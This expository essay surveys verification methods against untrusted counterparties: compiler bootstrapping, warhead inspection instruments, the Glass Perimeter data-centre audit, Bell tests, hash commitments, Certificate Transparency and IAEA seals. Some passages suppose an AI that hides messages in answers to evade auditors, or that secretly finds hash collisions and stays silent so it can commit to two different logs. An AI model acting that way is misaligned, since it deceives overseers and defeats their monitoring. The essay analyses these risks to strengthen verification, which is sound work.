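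If it matches, A contains only what is in its source code, unless B has been making the same addition. A mismatch may be harmless, for example if the compiler writes the date into its output, but the verifier then knows which part to examine.

B only has to be free of a trick that would affect A in the same way. It can be a poor compiler, or even a dishonest one, in other respects. An old compiler whose makers had never heard of A would work well. One from the same supplier might not, and if the counterparty wrote every compiler in use, the chance that both are compromised in the same way could be high. Wheeler's method also can't show whether the source code is harmless. A counterparty that writes software too advanced for humans to follow might put the flaw openly in the source code.

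Some programmers avoid starting from any large piece of machine code. They write a seed, a program so short that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then use that tool to build a better one, and so on until they have a modern compiler. In 2023 GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software, reported that it had traced a collection of more than 22,000 packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. The early steps still ran on an ordinary processor under an existing operating system, which no one had rebuilt in this way. A verifier must also read the source code at every later step, but can then add the compiler to its trusted base, the set of tools it can check without relying on the counterparty.

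### An instrument that two enemies must trust

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a harder version of the scanner problem for decades. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle its warheads, and a foreign inspector must confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. The inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the weapon works. The usual solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the detailed measurement internally and shows only a green or red light.

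Certification is the host's check that the instrument is safe to use near a warhead and won't leak secrets, for example by radio or in its memory. Authentication is the inspector's check that the instrument measures what it should and hasn't been rigged to show a green light whatever it measures. The two checks conflict because each side would like to examine the instrument in private, and whoever does so last could alter it. The host also won't let an inspector take home an instrument that has been next to a warhead, so the inspector has to authenticate it beforehand and make sure nobody touches it until the measurement.

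One response is to design the instrument together. British and Norwegian specialists did this in a project that began in 2007, although Norway has no nuclear weapons. They kept their information barrier simple so that both sides could understand every part of it. Joint design works best between engineers of similar ability. If one side is far more capable, it could propose a flawed circuit that the other side approves without noticing the flaw.

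Another response is to make several identical units and choose among them at random. If the host supplies ten, the inspector uses one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered one unit, the chance that the inspector uses it is one in ten. If the host has altered more than one, the inspector takes apart at least one of them. Even if the inspector recognises an altered unit only half the time, the host's best chance of getting one used without detection is still one in ten. At that rate, if all ten were altered, the chance of the inspector missing all nine would be one in 512.

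But that last figure assumes the inspector's mistakes are independent. If the host used look-alike cells such as those Dorschel and colleagues found, the inspector would make the same mistake nine times, and the altered unit would pass. As with the ten gate sensors, adding more units wouldn't help. For a less well-hidden change, random selection works very well, and it also gets around the problem that inspecting a chip destroys it.

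In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype instrument for warhead inspections that leaves fewer places to hide a change. It uses the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, compared with tens of billions in a large modern chip, and they are big enough to see with a light microscope. Its age also helps, because nobody who made a 6502 in the 1970s could have expected it to be used in a warhead inspection, so nobody had a reason to build in a back door for one. The weak point is that a host could put a new chip in an old package, so the inspector would want to buy the processors second-hand from many sellers and look inside a random few.

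A processor this slow can still compare a radiation measurement with a reference, but it couldn't monitor a data centre. It could also measure a drone using a row of light beams across the gate, because counting the beams the wing blocks takes hardly any computation.

Some instruments have no electronics. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for warheads in 2014. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* uses it as a model for inspecting secretive governments and companies. The instrument uses tubes of gel containing tiny drops of liquid. A neutron that hits a drop can turn it into a bubble, and people can count the bubbles by eye. To compare a container with a reference warhead, the inspector puts tubes around each and passes neutrons through both.

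To protect its secrets, the host puts some bubbles in each tube in advance. Suppose a real warhead adds 600 bubbles to one tube. The host starts that tube with 400, so that it ends up with 1,000, and sets every other tube to reach the same total. The inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in each tube and learns nothing about the weapon. A dummy that adds only 450 bubbles to the first tube would leave its total at 850.

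A dishonest host could prepare a tube with 550 bubbles so that the dummy passes. The host must therefore bring two sets of tubes, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the container. If the special tube ends up by the reference warhead, it shows 1,150 bubbles, which exposes the cheating. A cheat would escape detection half the time in one round, but only one time in 32 over five rounds. A team at Princeton tested the idea in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads.

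The method shows only that two objects match, not that the reference is a real warhead. The inspector still has to get the reference from a credible source, such as a deployed missile chosen at random.

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that a party that refuses an inspection that can't expose its secrets has in effect confessed. This inference, like treating a drone plant's silence as an admission, works only if honest parties almost never refuse. But an honest host might reasonably doubt that the instrument is as safe as its designers think, and one reader of the essay replied that a sufficiently paranoid organisation will see any outside access as a risk.

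### The Glass Perimeter

In 2026 a proposal called the Glass Perimeter, based on a draft by Naci Cankaya, applied similar reasoning to data centres. It assumes that two hostile states will probably never agree on a chip that both trust. Each would therefore use its own computers, and only light would pass between them.

A cable brings requests into the building and carries the AI's answers out. At the boundary, an optical splitter sends part of the light to a computer that belongs to the verifier. The splitter has no electronics, so there is no chip to tamper with. The verifier's computer can see everything that leaves, which would normally alarm the data centre's owner, but it may send the verifier only a serial number, a hash of the traffic (a short fingerprint that would expose any later change), and a digital signature. The owner relays these messages and can calculate the same hashes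 to check that no secrets are leaving with them. Cankaya's design hashes fixed slices of traffic instead of individual answers, because a computer sophisticated enough to detect where one answer ends would be harder to trust.

The verifier then picks some of the traffic to audit. The owner delivers the original request, the answer and the AI model to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side has another computer. Both computers rerun the calculation to see if it gives the same fingerprint. The verifier's computer also checks whether the agreement allowed the request and the answer, and only its verdict leaves the room.

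Suppose a share *p* of the traffic breaks the agreement and the verifier checks *n* items at random. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean checks, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that violations make up less than about 3/*n* of the traffic, whatever the size of the data centre. Three hundred clean checks lower this limit to 1 per cent, and 10,000 lower it to 0.03 per cent.

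"95 per cent confidence" here means that a data centre with more violations than the limit would pass all the checks at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the owner is honest. If an official thinks the only alternatives are perfect compliance and violations at exactly the 3/*n* rate, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to raise the official's confidence in compliance from 75 to 98 per cent. But a cheat that broke the rules only once in a million answers would pass 10,000 checks 99 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be about 1.01.

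The rule works much better against widespread cheating than rare cheating. A data centre that sends ten million answers a day could pass 10,000 clean audits and still have sent nearly 3,000 forbidden ones. This may be tolerable if the agreement limits how much computing goes to a certain purpose, but not if a single answer could contain the design of a weapon.

The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*, and if the AI can hide a message in an answer that no auditor would question, there is no limit. The audits also don't cover anything that leaves by another route, such as a hidden cable or a radio, or an undeclared second data centre. The verifier therefore also needs people who can inspect the building in person.

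Rerunning a calculation must also give exactly the same result, which takes some care with AI models. Training a model is harder to audit than using one, because thousands of chips exchange data for long periods with no separate requests and answers to check. Newer training methods split the work between groups of chips that communicate less often. This might let auditors check one group at a time, but that is still speculation. The scheme is an early draft, and its supporters say many parts need much more work.

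Its most important assumption for an agreement with AI systems is that each side has its own computers. Two states with their own chip industries may well have them. But if humans had let AI systems take over chip design and manufacture, they would have to run their half of the audit on hardware those systems had built, and the glass between the two computers would be of little use.

### Testing a box without opening it

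Quantum physics lets a verifier buy a device from an adversary, never look inside, and still prove that the numbers it produces are random and that its maker couldn't have known them all in advance. Physicists call this device-independent certification.

The device consists of two boxes. In each round, the verifier presses one of two buttons on each box, and each box displays either +1 or −1. The verifier multiplies the two displayed numbers and, after many rounds, works out the average product for each of the four combinations of buttons. Write *E*₁₂ for the average when the verifier presses button 1 on the first box and button 2 on the second, and similarly for the others. The score is

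*S* = *E*₁₁ + *E*₁₂ + *E*₂₁ − *E*₂₂

Suppose the maker has loaded the boxes with answers in advance. In a given round, the first box will show *a*₁ or *a*₂, depending on the button, and the second will show *b*₁ or *b*₂. The round then contributes *a*₁(*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₂(*b*₁ − *b*₂) to the score. All four numbers are +1 or −1, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Neither the total nor its average over many rounds can exceed 2. This limit is a version of a theorem that John Bell published in 1964, and checking a device against it is called a Bell test.

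Boxes that contain entangled particles, whose properties are linked in a way that ordinary objects can't copy, can score up to 2√2, or about 2.83. A score above 2 therefore means that the maker can't have loaded all the answers. The higher the score, the less anyone can know about them beforehand. If quantum mechanics is correct, the best possible chance of guessing one box's answer is

½ + ½√(2 − *S*²/4)

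The highest possible chance of a correct guess is 100 per cent at a score of 2, about 87 per cent at 2.4, and 50 per cent at 2.83, which is no better than guessing a coin toss.

Stefano Pironio and colleagues demonstrated this in 2010 with two atoms in separate chambers about a metre apart. From 3,016 rounds with a score of about 2.41, they certified 42 random bits with 99 per cent confidence. In 2018 a team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology certified 1,024 bits using particles of light and stations 187 metres apart.

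The verifier doesn't have to trust what is inside the boxes for the proof to hold, but the boxes must not be able to communicate during a round. If one could signal to the other which button the verifier had pressed, they could fake any score, even 4, with answers chosen in advance. The verifier can prevent this with shielding or distance. Light takes about 0.6 millionths of a second to travel 187 metres, so two boxes that far apart can't exchange a signal if both must answer within that time. To rely on distance, the verifier needs a reliable measurement of it and very good clocks that the counterparty has not set.

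The verifier must also choose the buttons in a way that the maker can't predict or influence. A maker who knew the sequence could load the boxes with the right answers for every round. So the verifier needs a source of randomness, such as dice, and has to keep the results away from the boxes until the moment of pressing. The test can turn a small supply of randomness into a larger one, but it needs some to start with.

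The verifier must count every round, including those in which a box gives no answer. Otherwise the maker could program the boxes to give no answer whenever the buttons pressed would make the test hard to pass. The verifier must also record the answers where the counterparty can't change them, and do the arithmetic on paper or on a computer that the counterparty doesn't control. The boxes must have no way to send their answers out afterwards, or the numbers will be random but no longer secret.

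A successful test gives the official unpredictable numbers for choosing which of ten scanners to take apart or which answers to audit, but an official with trustworthy dice could make those choices without it. The test proves nothing about what left the drone plant. If the counterparty supplied the official's dice, clocks and notebook, two boxes connected by a wire under the floor could score 2.8 without the official noticing.

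## Can records be protected against later rewriting?

An accurate scanner is of little use to the official if the counterparty can change its readings a year later, when an inquiry begins. Changes to a digital file may leave no trace, unlike changes to a paper ledger, which usually leave marks. Anyone who can write to the disk can change both the file and its recorded date. Cryptographers can't prevent such changes, but they have known since about 1990 how to make them detectable.

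### A fingerprint in the newspaper

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Calculating a hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

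Suppose the drone plant publishes a hash of tonight's gate log, called a hash commitment, and keeps the log private. Months later it hands over the log, and the official calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the log since the plant published the first one. The plant should add a long random number to the log before hashing it, and reveal the number later with the log. Otherwise an outsider could guess what a short log might contain, hash each guess, and see which one matched.

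A commitment is useful only if people can agree on when it appeared. A trusted service could stamp each hash with the date, but it could also backdate one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed linking the stamps, so that each new certificate contains a hash of the one before. To backdate a document, the service would have to change every certificate issued since the false date, and its customers already hold those. In 1995 Surety, a company the two men founded, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, so that a forger would also have to alter the printed copies held in libraries.

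According to Haber and Stornetta's later summary, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the method depends on a one-way hash function, meaning one that is easy to calculate and hard to reverse, and on certain hash values staying available. A counterparty that ran the only archive of the newspaper could therefore defeat the method without breaking the hash function.

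Timestamps can also show that a file was finished *after* some moment. Dave Bayer, Stuart Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that the file must include something nobody could have predicted, which is why kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. The official could roll dice at midnight, have the plant put the result in the log, and require the hash by one o'clock, so that the plant had to finish the file within that hour. The plant could still have invented the readings beforehand, but it could not wait to see what the official found the next day before finishing the log.

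### Three hashes for one record

A plant with ten thousand readings a day can't print a hash for each. It can combine them all into one with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who devised it in 1979. Here is a tree for eight readings, where H stands for the hash function:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Readings | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆, *h*₇, *h*₈ (one for each reading) |
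| Pairs | *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ |
| Fours | *h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), and likewise *h*₅₆₇₈ |
| Root | H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) |

The plant prints only the root. To prove later that the third reading belongs to the tree, it gives the official that reading and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The official then works upwards:

1. Hash the reading to get *h*₃.
2. Combine *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
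3. Combine *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with the root in the newspaper.

If the plant has changed the reading, *h*₃ and every hash above it will be different. Doubling the number of readings adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof needs 14 hashes for ten thousand readings and 20 for a million.

A tree can also show that a growing log still contains its old entries. Suppose the log held four readings on Monday, with the root *h*₁₂₃₄, and eight on Tuesday. An official who kept Monday's root needs only *h*₅₆₇₈ to calculate Tuesday's root. If the result matches the root provided on Tuesday, Monday's four readings are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Engineers call this a consistency proof, and a log that can always supply one is append-only.

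### Certificate Transparency

Billions of people rely on such logs whenever they use the web. A browser connecting to a bank has to check that it hasn't reached an impostor. It does this using a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, most of which can vouch for any website.

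In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public. It came out in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had detected the false certificate because Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the browser.

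DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found signs of tampering in the logs. It concluded that a lack of suspicious entries couldn't show that nothing had happened, which amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1.

Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published the design for Certificate Transparency in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to several public logs, which are append-only Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it can't get Chrome to accept it without leaving a log entry or at least a signed promise of one. Outside monitors read the logs continuously, so a bank can find out about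 any certificate in its name that it never requested.

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested. The security company Symantec, which owned the authority that issued it, at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. People could tell from the log that Symantec's first count was far too low because website owners knew which certificates they had requested. An official reading the drone plant's log can't make a similar comparison without some other information about what left the plant.

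The logs are also very sensitive to damage. In 2021 a single wrong bit got into Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. An outside monitor found that the tree no longer matched the log's entries. DigiCert couldn't correct the mistake without contradicting a root it had already signed, so it had to stop adding to the log.

### When two people see two different logs

A log keeper can still cheat by keeping two trees. It could show a victim in Iran a tree containing a false certificate for Google, and show Google a tree without it. Each tree would be consistent, and every proof would be valid. Someone could detect the fraud only by comparing the two roots.

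Suppose the drone plant's log keeper shows the official at the gate a root beginning with 7f3a and shows a colleague in the capital one beginning with 91c2. The two message each other to compare roots, but the log keeper also runs the network. It changes 7f3a to 91c2 in one message and 91c2 to 7f3a in the other, so both conclude that they have seen the same log. Asking the log keeper for more proofs wouldn't help, because it can supply valid ones for either tree.

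If the two people sign their messages, the log keeper can't change them without forging a signature or controlling the devices they use to read and write. It can still block messages, but if the two have agreed to compare roots every Friday, they will notice when one doesn't arrive. The messages can also travel very slowly. A root is only 64 characters long, so they can send it on a postcard or with a traveller. They can also publish it in a printed newspaper, if the counterparty doesn't print the paper and everyone gets the same edition.

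Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers and monitors to exchange roots, which they called gossip, but browser makers never adopted it widely. Chrome relies partly on requiring promises from logs run by at least two operators, both of which would have to cheat. Some newer systems use witnesses, outside organisations that sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If every user insists on signatures from three of five witnesses, a log keeper can't show users conflicting versions of the log unless at least one witness signs both. If users insist on four of five, at least three would have to sign both.

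### What a commitment leaves open

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the date the hash was published, but not that its contents were true when someone entered them. If the counterparty has compromised the scanner, the hash of a false reading will still match.

It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, since the plant could leave out the large drone's exit before calculating the root. Having the gate number the crossings in sequence helps somewhat, because a jump from 4,116 to 4,118 shows that an entry is missing. This works only if the counterparty doesn't control the counter.

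The plant may also have committed to other versions. Suppose it writes 1,024 logs for the year, each with a different account of what happened, puts them all in one Merkle tree, and prints the root. When an inquiry begins, it picks the log that best fits what the official has found out and produces ten hashes, which correctly prove that this log was in the tree all along. To prevent this, the two sides have to agree beforehand on one log per night, in a set format, with a set place in the tree.

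Despite these gaps, the counterparty's log can have some value as evidence if the counterparty must commit to it before learning what the official knows. Suppose the log must state the load of every truck, and the official's hidden scale weighs one truck in ten, chosen at random. A cheating plant falsifies one entry a night. If the plant can edit the log after learning what the scale recorded, the two will always agree, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the plant has to publish the hash first, each false entry has one chance in ten of contradicting the scale. A cheating plant would then go undetected for 20 nights with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Twenty nights of agreement therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 8, which raises the official's confidence from 75 to 96 per cent.

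### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some manufacturers have built a similar protection into cameras. Leica released a camera with this feature in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Google have since added it to some of their devices. A chip in the camera holds a secret key and uses it to sign the hash of each picture as the camera takes it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has edited the picture since.

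The signature shows which key signed the picture, but not what was in front of the lens. A camera pointed at a good enough screen will sign a picture of something that never happened. The chip or its software may also have a flaw. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that another camera had taken.

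The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings can settle disputes about what happened, and that knowing a recording might exist gives witnesses a reason to be careful and honest, even if nobody ever plays it. If convincing fakes become common, a recording becomes only as trustworthy as the person vouching for it, and witnesses have less reason to be careful. A party caught on genuine video can also dismiss it as a fake.

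Don Fallis, another philosopher, describes the loss in terms close to a likelihood ratio. A video of an event is strong evidence when such a video would be very unlikely to exist if the event hadn't happened, and it becomes more likely to exist anyway when fakes are easy to make. Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks such fears are overblown. He points out that people have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and that trust in pictures has always depended on social habits of checking them and punishing forgers. This seems right for a newspaper whose rivals can send their own photographers, but it is less reassuring if the counterparty both makes the recordings and checks them.

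Timestamps can preserve some of what Rini fears losing. If people publish hashes of today's recordings now, nobody will be able to pass off a fake made with 2035 tools as one of those recordings. This does not protect against fakes that are already possible today.

### What if someone breaks the mathematics?

These methods rest on the unproven assumption that finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so such files must exist. People rely on it because nobody knows how to find them. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

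Some hash functions that cryptographers trusted have turned out to be insecure. In 2004 researchers found a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, for the popular function MD5 (1991). In 2017 Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, found one for SHA-1 (1995). Neither result made it practical to match the hash of an existing file, which is much harder. But a counterparty that writes its own log can cheat with only a collision, because it can prepare two versions with the same hash, publish the hash, and decide later which version to produce.

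Archivists can replace a weakening hash function by hashing the old records together with the old proofs, using a stronger function, but only if they learn of the weakness before someone exploits it.

On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the public a warning of this kind. They announced that, while testing their unreleased models, they had independently found flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. They didn't name any algorithm, and they are keeping their techniques secret.

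The best official clue is the remedy that the US National Security Agency had recommended three days earlier, in a release urging operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately (NSA, 2026). Those methods replace public-key cryptography, which people use to agree on secret keys and to sign files. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes a part of the agency's guidance that also concerns key agreement, signatures and certificates. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened the algorithms it lists.

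Outsiders have gone further. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken one such curve, P-256. Cryptographers may call a method broken even when the attack is still impractical. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA, an older public-key method, was affected too. Neither the companies nor the government had confirmed any of this by 5 December.

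Other findings from 2026 are public:

| Kind of cryptography | What the public knows | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key methods now in use | Probably the subject of the undisclosed findings; no official source names an algorithm | No immediate and widespread threat, according to US agencies |
| HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature | Claude helped find an attack that weakens it significantly | None |
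| Structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards | Anthropic published theoretical results in November | None in practice |
| AES, a cipher for encrypting data with a shared key | Claude helped find a new attack on a version with fewer steps than the real one | None |
| Hash functions | No reported weakness | None known |

The results on HAWK and AES come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). In response to the work on lattices, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that this assessment doesn't appear to cover the undisclosed findings.

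The lack of any reported weakness in hash functions is weak evidence that they are safe, since the companies named no algorithms of any kind. The claim that the post-quantum standards are unaffected is slightly better evidence. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, and SHA-256 is one it can use. If that claim is right, these functions are presumably sound for that purpose. But SLH-DSA's designers deliberately avoided relying on collisions being hard to find, and a dishonest log keeper would want a collision.

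If the suspicions about P-256 are right, signed records are more vulnerable than printed hashes. Many Certificate Transparency logs sign their roots with P-256, and the standard for signed photographs also allows it. A forger who broke P-256 could sign false roots and pictures, but couldn't change a log whose hash was already printed in the newspaper. The NSA also warned that signing methods built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the devices.

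The cryptographer Matthew Green was fairly optimistic in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July. He argued that people are already replacing their public-key methods, so this is a good time for AI to become good at testing the candidate replacements. He made an exception for the possibility that AI breaks all the hard problems or that we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. Commitments and signatures would still be possible in that world.

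Cryptographers trust a method once many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but this works only if anyone who succeeds tells the others. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government. An AI counterparty that learned how to find collisions in SHA-256 would benefit more from keeping quiet and continuing to use a single hash to commit to two different logs. If only AI systems could find such a weakness, another year without an announcement would give humans almost no evidence that SHA-256 was secure.

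An AI could say that a hash function is safe whether or not it is, but people can check a claim to have broken one. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it works. An attack that only reduces the effort needed to break the function is harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

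### Copies that nobody can reach all at once

Long before hash functions, people protected records by giving copies to many different owners. In 1954 the publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers new pages on the Bering Sea and other subjects, and told them to put these in place of the article on Lavrentiy Beria, the executed head of the secret police. The publisher couldn't replace the pages itself, and libraries abroad kept the article. Copies give less protection when the seller can still delete them, as Amazon did in 2009 when it remotely removed copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its customers' Kindles after a dispute over the rights.

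Stanford University's libraries started LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", in 1999 to preserve journals that publishers were moving online. Each library keeps a copy on its own computer. From time to time, a computer polls a random sample of the others about one journal. Each replies with a hash of its copy mixed with a fresh random number, so it can't reuse an old answer. If nearly all the replies match the first computer's copy, it does nothing. If nearly all differ, it repairs its copy from one of theirs. If the vote is split, it alerts a person, because accidents rarely damage many copies in the same way and the split may be a sign of an attack.

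Petros Maniatis and colleagues described this voting scheme in 2003. They assumed an attacker with unlimited computers and false identities. The system has no long-term secret keys to steal, and it limits how often the computers vote, so an attacker can't speed up the voting. In their simulations, even powerful attackers who worked for years had only a small chance of doing permanent damage before someone noticed. The computers exchange hashes to save time, but libraries that no longer trusted any hash function could compare the texts letter by letter.

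Suppose 20 libraries each hold a copy of the drone plant's log, and the counterparty has a 30 per cent chance of capturing each library, independently of the others. It then has about a 1.7 per cent chance of capturing a majority and less than one chance in 20 billion of capturing them all. One unaltered copy is enough to show that something is wrong, but not to prove which version is right. But if all 20 libraries run the same software, one flaw in it could let the counterparty capture every copy.

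Keeping 20 copies also takes 20 sets of equipment and staff, and any of the libraries could leak the log. A plant with trade secrets might refuse to hand over the log, but it can publish a hash without revealing its contents.

Hackers, faulty updates and people who learn to find hash collisions can't alter records on film or paper. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels of film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The film's makers expect it to last for centuries, and a person can examine it with a light and a lens. Someone who got into the building could burn the film or swap a reel, but a fire is hard to hide, and if copies were kept in many buildings, swapping them all would take many accomplices or machines.

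Printing ten thousand readings a day, at 50 to a page, would fill 73,000 pages a year. A year's daily roots would fit on eight pages, but they would protect the log only while the hash function remained secure. As a compromise, the official could choose 50 readings at random each day and print them in full on one page. If the counterparty later rewrote 1 per cent of the readings, one day's page would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and five days' pages would have a 92 per cent chance. If it altered a single reading, that reading would be missing from the printed page 199 times in 200. The official would also have to keep the choice secret, because a counterparty that knew which readings were on paper would avoid altering them.

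## Can seals and cameras stand in for inspectors who are not there?

Film, paper and hashes preserve what a verifier has already learned. But an inspector who weighs a cylinder of uranium in January and flies home also needs to know that the same uranium is still inside in March. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls this "continuity of knowledge".

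The IAEA has too few inspectors to watch everything in person. In 2023 it had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of about 39 people a day. That year it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals, compared with 1,133 cameras and about 28,200 seals in 2009.

### Counting, weighing and sampling

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with their own measurements. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking. Inspectors count the items to see whether whole containers are missing. They weigh some items and measure their radiation, with an accuracy of a few per cent, to see whether part of the contents is missing. A state could also remove a little at a time over a long period, so inspectors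 send samples to laboratories that can usually measure to better than 1 per cent.

For a plant that handles uranium as powder or gas, the sum is:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 1,020 left. If inspectors measure 1,015, the total is 5 kilograms short, but a 1 per cent measurement error would be about 10 kilograms, so they can't tell whether uranium was stolen or the scale was slightly inaccurate. The same percentage error could hide more uranium at a larger plant.

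Without seals and cameras, inspectors would also have to measure very often. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, within a month if the material is highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it in full.

### A metal cap, a loop of fibre and a camera

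The agency's simplest seal is a wire with a metal cap. Staff first photograph the inside of the cap, where random scratches and smears of solder form a pattern that no other cap shares. An inspector then threads the wire through whatever holds the container shut and fastens the ends of the wire inside the cap. At a later visit, an inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the pattern with the photograph. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, tampering changes the pattern.

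This seal doesn't keep anyone out. A broken seal doesn't show when it broke, or whether the damage was deliberate or accidental. The seal also doesn't reveal a hole in the back of the container, so inspectors must examine the wire, the walls and the welds as well.

Another seal, called COBRA, uses a loop made of many plastic fibres. When the inspector closes it, the ends of the fibres form a random pattern. The inspector shines a light through the fibres and photographs the dots of light, then takes another picture at the next visit and compares the two on the spot.

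An electronic version sends a pulse of light around a glass fibre about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. Inspectors can compare that record with the openings the plant has declared. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its data and can no longer produce a valid record. The plant's own staff may attach this seal, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

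Inspectors mount a camera where it covers the whole storage area. They set the interval between pictures to be shorter than the time anyone would need to remove a container, so that at least two pictures show any movement and its direction. A portable model described in the 2011 handbook could store 150,000 pictures, enough for 104 days at one a minute, and its batteries lasted up to 100 days. In 2014 about a third of the agency's cameras had a remote connection to Vienna, and inspectors had to collect the recordings from the rest.

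The host owns the building, the electricity and often the network, so the camera has to protect its pictures against later editing, much as Leica's and Sony's signing cameras do. The camera's case also records attempts to open it. The host can still switch off the lights or cut the power, but this leaves a gap in the record.

Older equipment often relied on a secret key, and anyone who can check a picture with that key can also forge one. The newer cameras use public-key cryptography, so the agency can let the host or another inspectorate check the pictures without enabling them to forge any. That advantage depends on the public-key methods that came under suspicion in December 2026.

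Sometimes the operator also owns the instrument. The handbook describes a plutonium plant where inspectors share the operator's network of 142 neutron detectors. An inspector can test such a system by having it measure a radioactive source of known strength, though a system containing a trojan could still pass.

When material is hard to reach and measure again, the agency often covers each plausible removal route with two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera. As with the two sets of gate sensors, a single trick is then less likely to defeat both.

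### Ninety-four seals

The agency has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system before relying on it. Published tests show why. In 1997 Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported on 94 types of mechanical and electronic seal, made by companies or by the US government, and had found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat them all. A seal's price was a poor guide to its security. Johnston and Garcia also thought that minor, inexpensive changes to the design or use of many of the seals could dramatically improve them.

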